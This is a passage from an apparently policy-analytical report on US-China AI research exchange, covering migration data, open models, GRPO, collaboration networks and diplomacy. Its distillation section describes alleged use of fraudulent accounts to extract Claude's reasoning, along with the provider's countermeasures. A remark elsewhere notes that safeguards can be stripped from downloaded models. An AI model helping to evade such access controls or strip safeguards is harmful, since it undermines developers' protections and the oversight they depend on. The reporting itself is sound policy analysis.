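In the same report, nearly nine in ten colleges surveyed in autumn 2026 said that the visa process had reduced foreign enrolment. But the losses so far are mostly in master's degrees. Foreign master's enrolment fell by 22% in 2025–26, while foreign doctoral enrolment rose by 3%. Student visa records for October 2026 show the same split, with master's students down 15% on the year and doctoral students up 6%, according to Yeni Safak's *New international student enrollment in US falls 15% this fall*. Doctoral students do most of the research, so basic science has lost less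 than the overall fall in enrolment suggests. These doctoral figures cover all countries, though, so a rise in students from elsewhere could hide a fall from China.

### The 89% figure

Stanford HAI, citing its 2026 AI Index, wrote that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89% since 2017 and was "down 80% in the last year alone". Journalists have interpreted the 80% differently. Fortune (2026) wrote that the decline was "accelerating 80%", while The Next Web (2026) reported that 80% of the decline since 2017 had happened in the last year.

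Stanford's wording means a one-year fall of 80%. For every 100 people who came in 2017, 11 came in 2025, so 55 would have come in 2024. The last year would then account for 44 of the 89 lost, about half the decline. On The Next Web's reading, the 2024 figure would have been 82.

A larger problem is that the 89% fall in arrivals since 2017 that Stanford reported is probably a fall in net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) illustrates the claim with a chart of net flow, which for the United States peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. The full report doesn't print a 2017 value, but an 89% fall to 26.0 would put it at about 236, which would be consistent with the chart. The values for other countries come in twelfths, so these are probably monthly averages, and 26.0 would mean a net gain of about 312 people a year.

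Net flow can fall much more than arrivals. Suppose, using invented figures for arrivals and departures, that 400 researchers arrived each month in 2017 and 164 left, a net gain of 236. If 160 now arrive each month and 134 leave, the net gain is 26, a fall of 89%, while arrivals have fallen by only 60%. Stanford HAI reports that both arrivals and departures have been declining. If the net gain in 2017 was in fact about 236 a month, it rose for the next five years, through the trade war and the China Initiative, and collapsed after 2022.

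Some of the latest fall may disappear when the data are complete. The figures come from Zeki, a company that tracks careers through public profiles, which people often take months to update after moving. Until they do, Zeki assumes they haven't moved. That would hide recent moves in both directions and push the newest net figure towards zero. Averaging over twelve months smooths the figures but doesn't recover the missing moves. The true fall may still be large, and Zeki's own analysis put American arrivals and departures at "break even", according to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain*.

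The number is nearly useless for measuring competition with China because Zeki's database, as Stanford HAI explains in an appendix, covers 658,000 people in 21 countries, and China is not one of them. Someone who leaves Stanford for Tsinghua may drop out of the data. The decline could be due as much to Indian engineers, who have long made up a large share of those moving to the United States, as to Chinese researchers.

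### Who stays, who returns and who may travel

Studies that follow individuals give better evidence about Chinese researchers. According to CSET, nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed leading Chinese researchers who were working in the United States in 2019. Of the top 100, 87 were still doing research at American universities or companies in 2025, according to *CEIP study*, an item in the newsletter Ben's Bites.

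That is a high proportion after six years of investigations and hostile speeches. But these people already had careers, and many probably had families and permanent residence, so the result can't be used to predict what a 22-year-old in Beijing will choose. In joint papers, too, old partnerships lasted while new ones became rarer.

Some prominent researchers have returned to China. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI in September 2025 and now runs Tencent's work on large language models. Tian Yonglong, who earned his doctorate at MIT and worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, has joined him, according to The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencent's LLM team*. Two cases are little evidence of how many researchers return, but they show how much experience one person can bring back.

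China has also made it harder for such people to leave again. In 2025 Chinese authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026 some staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, whatever their seniority. In September Bloomberg reported that the requirement now extended to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and the number of people covered is not publicly known.

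Published rules that took effect on 15 September allow China to bar citizens from leaving the country if they break its laws on technology exports, as AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports. The draft controls on AI exports would make it easier to break those laws by accident.

The travel curbs could hurt China's own recruitment. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that China had done very well at bringing talent home but that "these might be one way journeys", as quoted in ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Chinese scientists in the United States who hope to keep working with American colleagues now have a reason to stay there, and ambitious students in China have a reason to leave before they become important enough to need permission to travel.

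### Did the United States train its rival?

In March 2019 Joseph Dunford, then the highest-ranking American general, told senators that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. The careers of Microsoft's former staff support a milder version of this complaint. Microsoft trained people who went on to lead some of China's strongest AI firms, and few Chinese universities could have trained them equally well at the time.

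The case that the United States gains from the movement of researchers is strongest for students. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, uses the term "capture effect" to describe how American universities attracted high-performing Chinese students and the country kept many of them. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), a New York Times report published in The Star, cites a 2020 estimate that nearly a third of the world's top AI researchers were Chinese and that most of those worked for American companies and universities. If nine in ten doctoral graduates stay, the United States gets most of the benefit of training them, although the proportion alone doesn't show whether the tenth who return matter more than the rest.

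Company laboratories are harder to judge, because their effect depends on what their staff would otherwise have done. In 2005 a gifted graduate in Beijing who couldn't join Microsoft's laboratory there might have taken a doctorate in America and stayed, so the laboratory may have kept some people in China whom the United States would have gained. By 2024 the alternative had changed, and many of the engineers Microsoft asked to move resigned and joined Chinese employers instead. Even if opening the laboratory in 1998 was a mistake, there is reason to hesitate before closing it now, since China would get most of the staff and Microsoft would lose their work.

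If Microsoft's lab closed, the United States would also lose some knowledge of Chinese research. Microsoft stayed in China partly to keep access to Chinese engineers, and those engineers have classmates at nearly every Chinese AI company. Nobody has measured the value of this contact, and some knowledge must also pass to China.

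## Published papers and open models as a way of sharing research

American and Chinese researchers can openly share papers and trained models without a common employer or a visa, and export law mostly doesn't restrict this. If they share enough this way, the rivalry has harmed basic research less than one would conclude from the number of joint papers.

WIRED's analysis of NeurIPS 2025 gives a rough idea of how much US and Chinese researchers use each other's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama was a key element of more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, according to The Deep View, and the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen was part of more than 60 papers by US authors. That makes over 160 uses of the other country's models, compared with 141 joint US-Chinese papers at the same conference. The two groups probably overlap, since a paper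 by authors in Beijing and Boston that used Llama would count in both. The figures also leave out the widespread borrowing of methods. Nearly every large language model, Chinese or American, uses the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

### From OpenAI to DeepSeek and back

One reinforcement learning method spread from the US to China and back. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The raw score isn't a good guide, because a right answer to an easy question deserves less credit than a right answer to a hard one. In 2017 OpenAI researchers published proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which became a standard method. PPO usually trains a second network to predict the score and gives the model credit for beating the prediction. For a large language model, the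 second network can be as big as the first, so it takes up a lot of memory.

In February 2024 researchers at DeepSeek published a cheaper variant called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It keeps most of PPO but drops the second network. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets credit according to how it compares with the others:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

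Here r_i is the score of answer i, A_i is its credit, and sd is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a credit of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then pushes the model towards the reasoning in its two successful attempts. If all eight answers were right, none would get any credit, because the model has nothing left to learn from that problem.

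DeepSeek used a method called GRPO to train R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1's weights (its trained parameters) with a report on how it had trained the model. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley had reproduced the main effect on a small scale. For about $30, they trained small versions of Alibaba's Qwen to solve arithmetic puzzles by trial and error. Later that year the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, used a modified GRPO to train its Olmo 3 models and published the weights, code and training data, which Chinese laboratories can use in turn.

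DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers, two of them built from Meta's Llama. American scientists could download an American model with Chinese improvements. This exchange required no agreement among OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and the Seattle institute.

### Papers, weights and training data

This exchange worked because DeepSeek explained its method. Weights alone would have been much less useful to the Berkeley group, who wanted to know how a model learns to reason. DeepSeek didn't release its training data or code, though, and Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts open models, soon organised a project to rebuild them.

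A paper by Alibaba's Qwen team and academic colleagues is a fuller example of sharing. They studied attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier words matter for the next one. They gave each attention unit a gate, a learned control that can turn the unit's output up or down, and found that this consistently improved large models. They published the code and test models, and Alibaba used the gate in its own Qwen3-Next models. NeurIPS (2025) named the paper one of the year's best. Anyone training a model can add the gate without using anything else from Alibaba.

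| What a laboratory releases | What a foreign scientist can do | What she can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Paid access to the model | Ask questions and study the answers | Look inside the model, or use it after the company withdraws it |
| Weights only | Run the model, examine its insides, retrain it | Learn how the laboratory made it |
| A paper explaining the method | Use the method in her own models | Check the claims on the original model |
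| Weights, paper, code and data | Repeat the whole project, if she can afford the computing | Ask about failed experiments, unless someone answers her emails |

Most laboratories don't release enough for anyone to repeat their work. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came without their training code, while only four had fully open code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. Paid access through a programming interface was the most common form of release, used for 45 of the 95 models. Stanford HAI warns that this makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results or check safety claims.

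Chinese developers are secretive too. China produced 30 of those 95 models, and at most 15 of the 95 had published training code. So at least half of the Chinese models lacked it, even if all 15 were Chinese. Anyone can use many of the models that the press calls open source, but only their makers know what data they were trained on. If such a model does well on a maths test, an outsider can't search its training data for the test questions.

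### Whether competition makes laboratories more open

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Zhipu (also called Z.ai, the maker of GLM) have all released strong open-weight models, and rivalry gives them good reasons to do so. A little-known company can win users abroad by giving its model away, especially if customers don't want to send their data to a server in China. This also suits a company that is short of chips, because users supply their own.

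The Chinese government encourages the release of open models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models together with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the State Council directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committees also cite researchers at a state academy who described cheap exports as a way to create lasting dependence on Chinese technology. The committees were arguing against these models, so they had reason to emphasize strategy over ordinary commerce. But the same release can serve both a company's aim of winning customers and the government's aim of gaining influence.

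Many American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that in August 2026 open-weight models received 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and that most of those models were Chinese. The committees argued that such data could drastically understate Chinese models' popularity, because companies can also run them privately. The data could also overstate it, because a firm that buys everything directly from OpenAI doesn't need OpenRouter. Price is a large part of Chinese models' appeal, with American models costing up to 30 times as much per unit of text.

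American companies and officials have responded by calling for more open American models. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Two congressional committees have made "Build the American Alternative" one of their main recommendations. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model in October 2026. Nvidia gains from any model that makes people buy chips, so it might have invested anyway. But the committees probably would not have asked for free American models if Chinese ones hadn't become so popular.

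Competition with China has probably increased openness about model weights, but competition in general seems to have reduced openness about methods. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, data or training time of several of their largest models. Chinese companies weren't close rivals in early 2023, so the secrecy must have begun mainly as a defence against other American firms, though competition with China may have prolonged it.

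A company that is behind has less to lose than a leader by giving its model away. If that is the main reason for Chinese openness, the openness may not last. Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, closed, and the committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July 2026 to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. China's draft export controls in October exempted open-source releases that were already public, so for now Beijing seems to prefer influence abroad to secrecy.

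### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American companies object when rivals distill theirs. Suspicion of DeepSeek dates from 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the company extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface, according to Just Security.

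Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) made the allegations much more specific. Anthropic, which doesn't sell its Claude models in China, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which makes good training material. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, but outsiders can't check those records.

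The US government took up the complaint. A White House memo in April described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", as quoted by Lawfare. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said that distillation was the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy and "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day in a statement translated in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It accused Washington of double standards, because American firms also distil Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. It also objected to American firms' "broad geographical restrictions"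 on who may use their products.

The ministry is right that distillation goes both ways. In early 2025, Stanford researchers improved a Qwen model, first with reasoning from Google's Gemini and then with reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. But DeepSeek had released R1 under a licence that explicitly allows this, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. The American companies are complaining about fake accounts and broken terms of service, which the ministry's statement hardly addresses. Not everyone sympathises with them. Fortune (2026) mentioned Anthropic's own copyright settlement alongside its complaint, and many authors would say that AI companies trained on their work without asking.

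How much the Chinese companies gained is disputed. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written by a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, estimates that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax came to 150–400 billion tokens (fragments of words). That is about 8 to 20 times the 20 billion tokens of comparable data for Olmo 3, and would be enough to improve a model meaningfully. But quantity is a crude measure, and a student model sometimes gets worse when it learns from a stronger teacher.

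Events in November 2026 suggest that distillation helped. Zhipu's next large model, GLM-5.5, fell behind schedule partly because American safeguards had become more effective, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That same week, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times its size thanks to a new design. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 and credits changes in architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Distillation probably saved these companies time and money on some skills, while much of their progress came from their own research.

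### How the dispute reduces openness

Distillers most want a model's reasoning, so American companies now hide it. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 model from users in 2024, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that many users can also no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the encrypted reasoning, because distillers used such edits to make Claude print it. According to Zhou, Anthropic said that its defences had cut the reasoning distillers could extract by 90–99% and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts.

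These defences also hinder honest scientists. Someone studying how a model reasons might want to change one earlier instruction and see whether its next steps change. With the newest Claude models, this is possible only if the interface discards the earlier reasoning. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on accounts for education and security research, because fraudsters often used them. Scientists in China can't lawfully buy Claude at all, while any American can download Qwen and examine it.

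A company can hide its models' answers and still publish papers. But if rivals can copy a model's skills from its answers, unpublished methods become a larger part of the company's remaining lead, so it has more reason to guard them. The dispute could also make Chinese scientists less candid. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, reports that Reuters documented how widespread distillation is in China largely by reading what Chinese researchers had published. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turning them into 10,750 bilingual training examples and using these to improve a Qwen model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research. Now that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions, a cautious team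 might use the same data but leave its origin out of the paper.

### Possible American limits on Chinese models

The United States hasn't banned Chinese open-weight models. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List in June 2026, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhipu is already on the list, but Americans can still download its models because the list restricts what Americans send to a company. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that export controls can do little about a model once its weights are public.

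Congress is considering narrower limits. A House bill introduced in October would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them, with exceptions for uses such as security research. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and others, along with models derived from them by retraining or distillation. Zhou thinks such rules could discourage American firms that serve the government from using Chinese models at all. University laboratories with defence contracts might react the same way. The rule on derived models would be especially awkward for them because so many American research models, including those of the Berkeley and Stanford groups, started from Qwen.

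The case for limits has some merit. The House committees report that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as an American model that its maker had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. However, these risks apply to powerful open models from any country, and the committees want American ones too. Uren found their account of the risks specific to Chinese models rather vague.

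### Whether open release is cooperation

Open release should count as cooperation in a loose sense when results flow back, even though the companies are rivals and some of them dislike each other. OpenAI published PPO, DeepSeek improved it, and the institute in Seattle improved DeepSeek's version and published that. Each group could check and correct the previous one's claims, which is much of what co-authors do for each other. Open release is not collaboration or coordination, because the groups don't work together or agree on a goal.

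Releasing only a model's weights is closer to giving away a product than to sharing research. Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor programming tool, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and kept the result proprietary. Moonshot gained some prestige, but others learned little about how either model works. Taking a model's answers through fake accounts is even less cooperative, since the model's developer is trying to prevent it.

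Even the best open release leaves out things a partner would provide. A scientist in Seattle can read DeepSeek's paper, but she can't ask DeepSeek to run another experiment, and she can't rely on the next release. A widening gap between the countries' models makes future releases harder to predict. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models, until recently three to six months behind, might fall as much as nine months behind. That gives Chinese companies more reason to keep giving their models away, but the models would be less useful to American researchers.

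## Research ties with other countries

Chinese and American scientists who find it harder to work together can still look for partners in other countries. Chinese scientists have probably found them, so competition has probably shifted their international research more than it has reduced it. However, some of this shift began long before the present rivalry, and the most detailed study of AI covers nothing after 2021.

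### Comparing real ties with chance

Gallo and colleagues use an example from 2021 to show how raw counts of joint papers can mislead. French scientists wrote 198 AI papers with Italians that year and only 52 with Tunisians. But France accounted for almost 15% of Tunisia's 352 international collaborations and about 5% of Italy's 3,630, so Tunisia was the closer partner relative to its size.

To compare every pair of countries fairly, Gallo and colleagues took nearly 2 million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 and drew a network for each year, in which the weight of the link between two countries was their number of joint papers. For each year they also generated 500 random networks. In these, every country keeps, on average, its real number of partner countries and its real total of joint papers, but chance decides who works with whom. The average across the random networks is the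 expected number of joint papers, and each pair gets a score:

z = (actual joint papers − expected joint papers) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly how much a pair's number of joint papers varies from one random network to the next. Suppose two countries have 300 joint papers in the average random network, with a standard deviation of 50. If they actually wrote 400, their score is +2. Gallo and colleagues called a tie significant if its average score for 2017 to 2021 was above 2. They scored citations between countries the same way.

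By this standard the United States had significant ties with 46 countries across South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China had only 17, mostly with neighbours and longtime partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam, even though the two countries published similar numbers of international papers. The tie between the United States and China was not significant. Their score fell further below zero between 2000 and 2021 even as they wrote more joint papers, and their citation score also fell.

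This method can't show whether competition reduced total cooperation. The random networks have the same totals as the real one, so if China and the United States collaborate less than the random networks predict, they must collaborate more than predicted with other partners. Part of China's growing closeness to other countries in these data therefore results from its weaker ties with the United States.

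Rivalry also can't explain the whole shortfall. Gallo and colleagues found that most of the largest producers of AI research were drifting apart, including the leading countries of Europe. A race for AI supremacy is not a plausible reason for France and Germany to drift apart. The big European countries were getting closer to smaller neighbours instead, perhaps because scientists in newer research systems look for experienced partners. Something similar probably happened to the United States and China, in addition to any effects of politics.

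### Countries that moved towards one side or both

Gallo and colleagues also followed the 30 most productive countries from 2000 to 2021 to see whether their ties with the United States and China grew stronger or weaker relative to chance.

| Direction of travel, 2000–2021 | Countries and territories |
|---|---|
| Towards the US, away from China | Britain, Germany |
| Towards China, away from the US | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
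| Towards China, no clear trend with the US | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |
| Towards both | Canada, France, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands |

These groups describe how countries' research ties changed, not how strong the ties were. India moved far from the United States but still had a significant tie with it at the end of the period. In the last group, Japan's ties grew faster with China, and France's grew faster with the United States.

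Gallo and colleagues call the countries in the last group bridges, and hope they will keep knowledge moving between the two sides. But this group is their least secure result. They repeated the analysis with two other kinds of random network. One gave much the same picture, except that Australia also moved towards both sides. The other swaps partners at random while keeping every country's total exact. With that method, no country moved towards both, and Canada, Italy and Japan moved towards neither. They trust their main method more because nobody knows how many swaps it takes to make such a network properly random. That is a fair reason, but a group that disappears when the method changes is weak support for a policy of relying on bridges. Britain and Germany moved towards the United States in all three versions, and India, Poland, South Korea and Taiwan moved from the United States towards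 China.

Simple counts from another database give similar results for Asia. ETO's *Singapore's no exception* finds that between 2016 and 2021, joint AI research with China grew faster than joint AI research with the United States in Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Australia. Australia and Japan had more collaborations with the United States than with China at the start of the period, but more with China by the end. South Korea and Taiwan still had more with the United States. China's growth alone could explain these changes.

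Both sets of figures end in 2021, before the October 2022 chip controls and before most of the tightening by American allies could have affected published papers. The trend for South Korea or Australia may have reversed since.

### China's newer partners and its lost grants

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute has data on countries' research ties with China up to 2024, although the data don't separate out AI. Pakistan had almost no research ties with China in 2005, but by 2019 it was China's seventh most intensive partner, ahead of Japan. Saudi Arabia rose from 46th place in 2005 to eighth in 2024, Belarus from 41st to 20th, and Iran from 35th to 25th.

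A small research system can rise far in such a ranking with few papers, and it also rises when others fall. Much of Pakistan's rise came from nanomaterials, so it is weak evidence about AI. Not every new tie was a response to American pressure. Italy's collaboration with China has grown since the early 2010s because Italian laboratories were short of money after the European debt crisis and their Chinese partners were not.

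ASPI's figures suggest that China's international collaborations have grown in total. The American share of them has almost halved since 2016, so the total must have risen unless joint work with Americans fell by about 45%. That seems unlikely, because the decline in joint work only began after 2019. Chinese scientists therefore appear to have more foreign partners than before, but not necessarily partners as good, since Aghion and colleagues found that the people who replaced lost American co-authors were less accomplished.

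American allies have cut public funding for joint research with China. Australian Research Council grants for projects with collaborators in China fell from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024. Britain's national funding agency spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 and £400,000 in 2022. When New Zealand renewed its science agreement with China in 2023, the two governments dropped nanotechnology and superconductors from the list of priorities and kept health, food and the environment. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) helped to start the debate with its 2018 report on Australian universities' work with the Chinese military, so it is not a neutral observer on this subject.

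Joint grant money for British and Chinese researchers almost disappeared, but their joint research only levelled off, from about 2021. Some of the decline may still be to come, because papers often appear years after the grant that paid for them. But a researcher in Leeds and another in Chengdu can write a paper together without a joint grant, each using money from home. In AI, the main expense is often computing time that one of them already has. Cutting joint grants probably stops large planned projects but leaves many small partnerships intact.

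### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also set up its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed at the 2025 World AI Conference. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement that creates WAICO, with its headquarters in Shanghai (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). Xinhua reported in November that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify the agreement. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

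The agreement gives basic research a small place. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, WAICO is meant to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, help members build their skills, and bring national strategies, rules and technical standards closer together. It is also meant to strengthen cooperation on AI science and technology and encourage joint work on open-source software. Its remit is civilian. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, mentions joint research as one way to build skills in developing countries.

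No research fund, laboratory or programme has followed so far. WAICO could pay for one, since the agreement lets it take money from companies and individuals as well as from members, and its governing council can set up new bodies. But Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said in November that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for the developing world.

The organisation's membership also makes it unlikely to do much for basic research. Pakistan and Vietnam, which the study by Gallo and colleagues lists among China's significant partners, have joined. Britain, Germany, Canada, France, Israel, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands were not among the 37 members that SESEC listed, so many of the foreign scientists who write AI papers with Chinese colleagues work in countries outside the organisation. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities.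 Training may matter more to them than joint papers, and some of the people China trains could become co-authors later.

Xi opened the 2026 World AI Conference the day after the signing. In his speech, which China Daily published as a full text (Xi, 2026), he made three concrete promises. China would offer developing countries a total of 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years, an average of 1,000 a year. It would work with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to set up centres for applying AI. It would also give 30 countries the use of a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. Xi praised openness, open source and sharing, but he did not offer joint basic research, which his 2018 letter had also left out.

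A Chinese government plan released around the conference came slightly closer. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of comments by specialists, Johanna Costigan points to the plan's line about "contributing global public scientific goods to the Global South". That sounds like China giving other countries its results rather than doing research with them. Kendra Schaefer, another specialist there, thinks WAICO is partly a way to get developing countries to adopt Chinese AI technology. She wasn't yet convinced that it would succeed, because China's earlier attempts to found such bodies hadn't done especially well.

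China says that any country may join Waico, and in November Xie Feng, its ambassador in Washington, invited the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. If the United States did join, the clause on science and technology might become useful, but there is no sign that it intends to.

### Pax Silica

George Chen, a consultant quoted by Ng and Chan, described WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that began in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) describes the group's purpose as securing the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and factories. Seven countries signed the founding declaration, and there were 25 signatories by August 2026. The European Commission signed for the European Union in June.

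A separate statement on AI, which 35 countries had signed by August, covers access to the technology and how to regulate it. Its signatories promise to favour growth over strict rules, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

Pax Silica has less to do with research than WAICO. On 15 November, ten participants signed a further declaration in San Francisco, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). It proposes five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, hubs for supply-chain security, and AI security and resilience, but none for joint research.

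The San Francisco declaration could still affect research, because it counts knowledge, along with goods, software and materials, among the sensitive technologies that members should protect. The ten governments also repeated an earlier promise to cooperate in enforcing their policies against "undue access, influence, or control". It isn't clear how far they will apply this to universities.

If they do, scientists who work with both sides will have the most to lose. Australia, India, Singapore and South Korea signed in San Francisco, and in the main analysis by Gallo and colleagues all four had been moving towards China. Israel and Japan, which had been moving towards both the United States and China, also signed. These governments now plan to protect technology together with Washington, but many of their AI researchers have spent two decades building ties with Chinese colleagues. South Korean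 scientists have so far been able to work with both American and Chinese co-authors. If South Korea began to treat unpublished AI research as sensitive knowledge, they might have to choose, as some American life scientists felt they had to after 2018, and Chinese researchers would lose one of the places where they have been finding new partners.

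## Talks on AI between the two governments

While the United States and China were recruiting other countries, they began to talk to each other about AI. They had no official dialogue on the subject in 2018, so this kind of cooperation has grown during the rivalry. Officials coordinate by discussing what each government should do at home and when it should warn the other. They have settled few details and agreed on nothing about basic research.

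### From California to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI at their California summit in November 2023. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2023), the Chinese statement was vaguer and listed AI with subjects such as counter-narcotics. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

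Biden and Xi went a little further in Lima in November 2024, when both governments stated that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a modest step, since neither country was known to want anything else, but it still seems to be the only specific limit on the use of AI that both governments have put in writing.

The talks resumed after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Standard reported that Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, confirming an earlier statement by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The first session took place four months later, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes it as part of a round of trade consultations. Bessent and Vice-Premier He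 Lifeng, who also negotiate tariffs, led the session, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

After the September summit, each government published its own list of results. Both lists include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another exchange in November, and a channel for the governments to warn each other about incidents, but they use different names for the technology. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and that the White House named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Chinese list, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and does not mention a new term.

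| Meeting | What the sides agreed on AI | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | To hold government talks | Both governments, in different words |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing new | Both, in separate statements |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To launch a regular dialogue | Bessent, then China's foreign ministry |
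| Washington, September 2026 | To meet again in November and set up an incident channel | Both governments, in similar words |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent |

Neither government has published a signed agreement on AI from any of these meetings. In September the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but it covers military crises in general, and they don't appear to have signed it yet.

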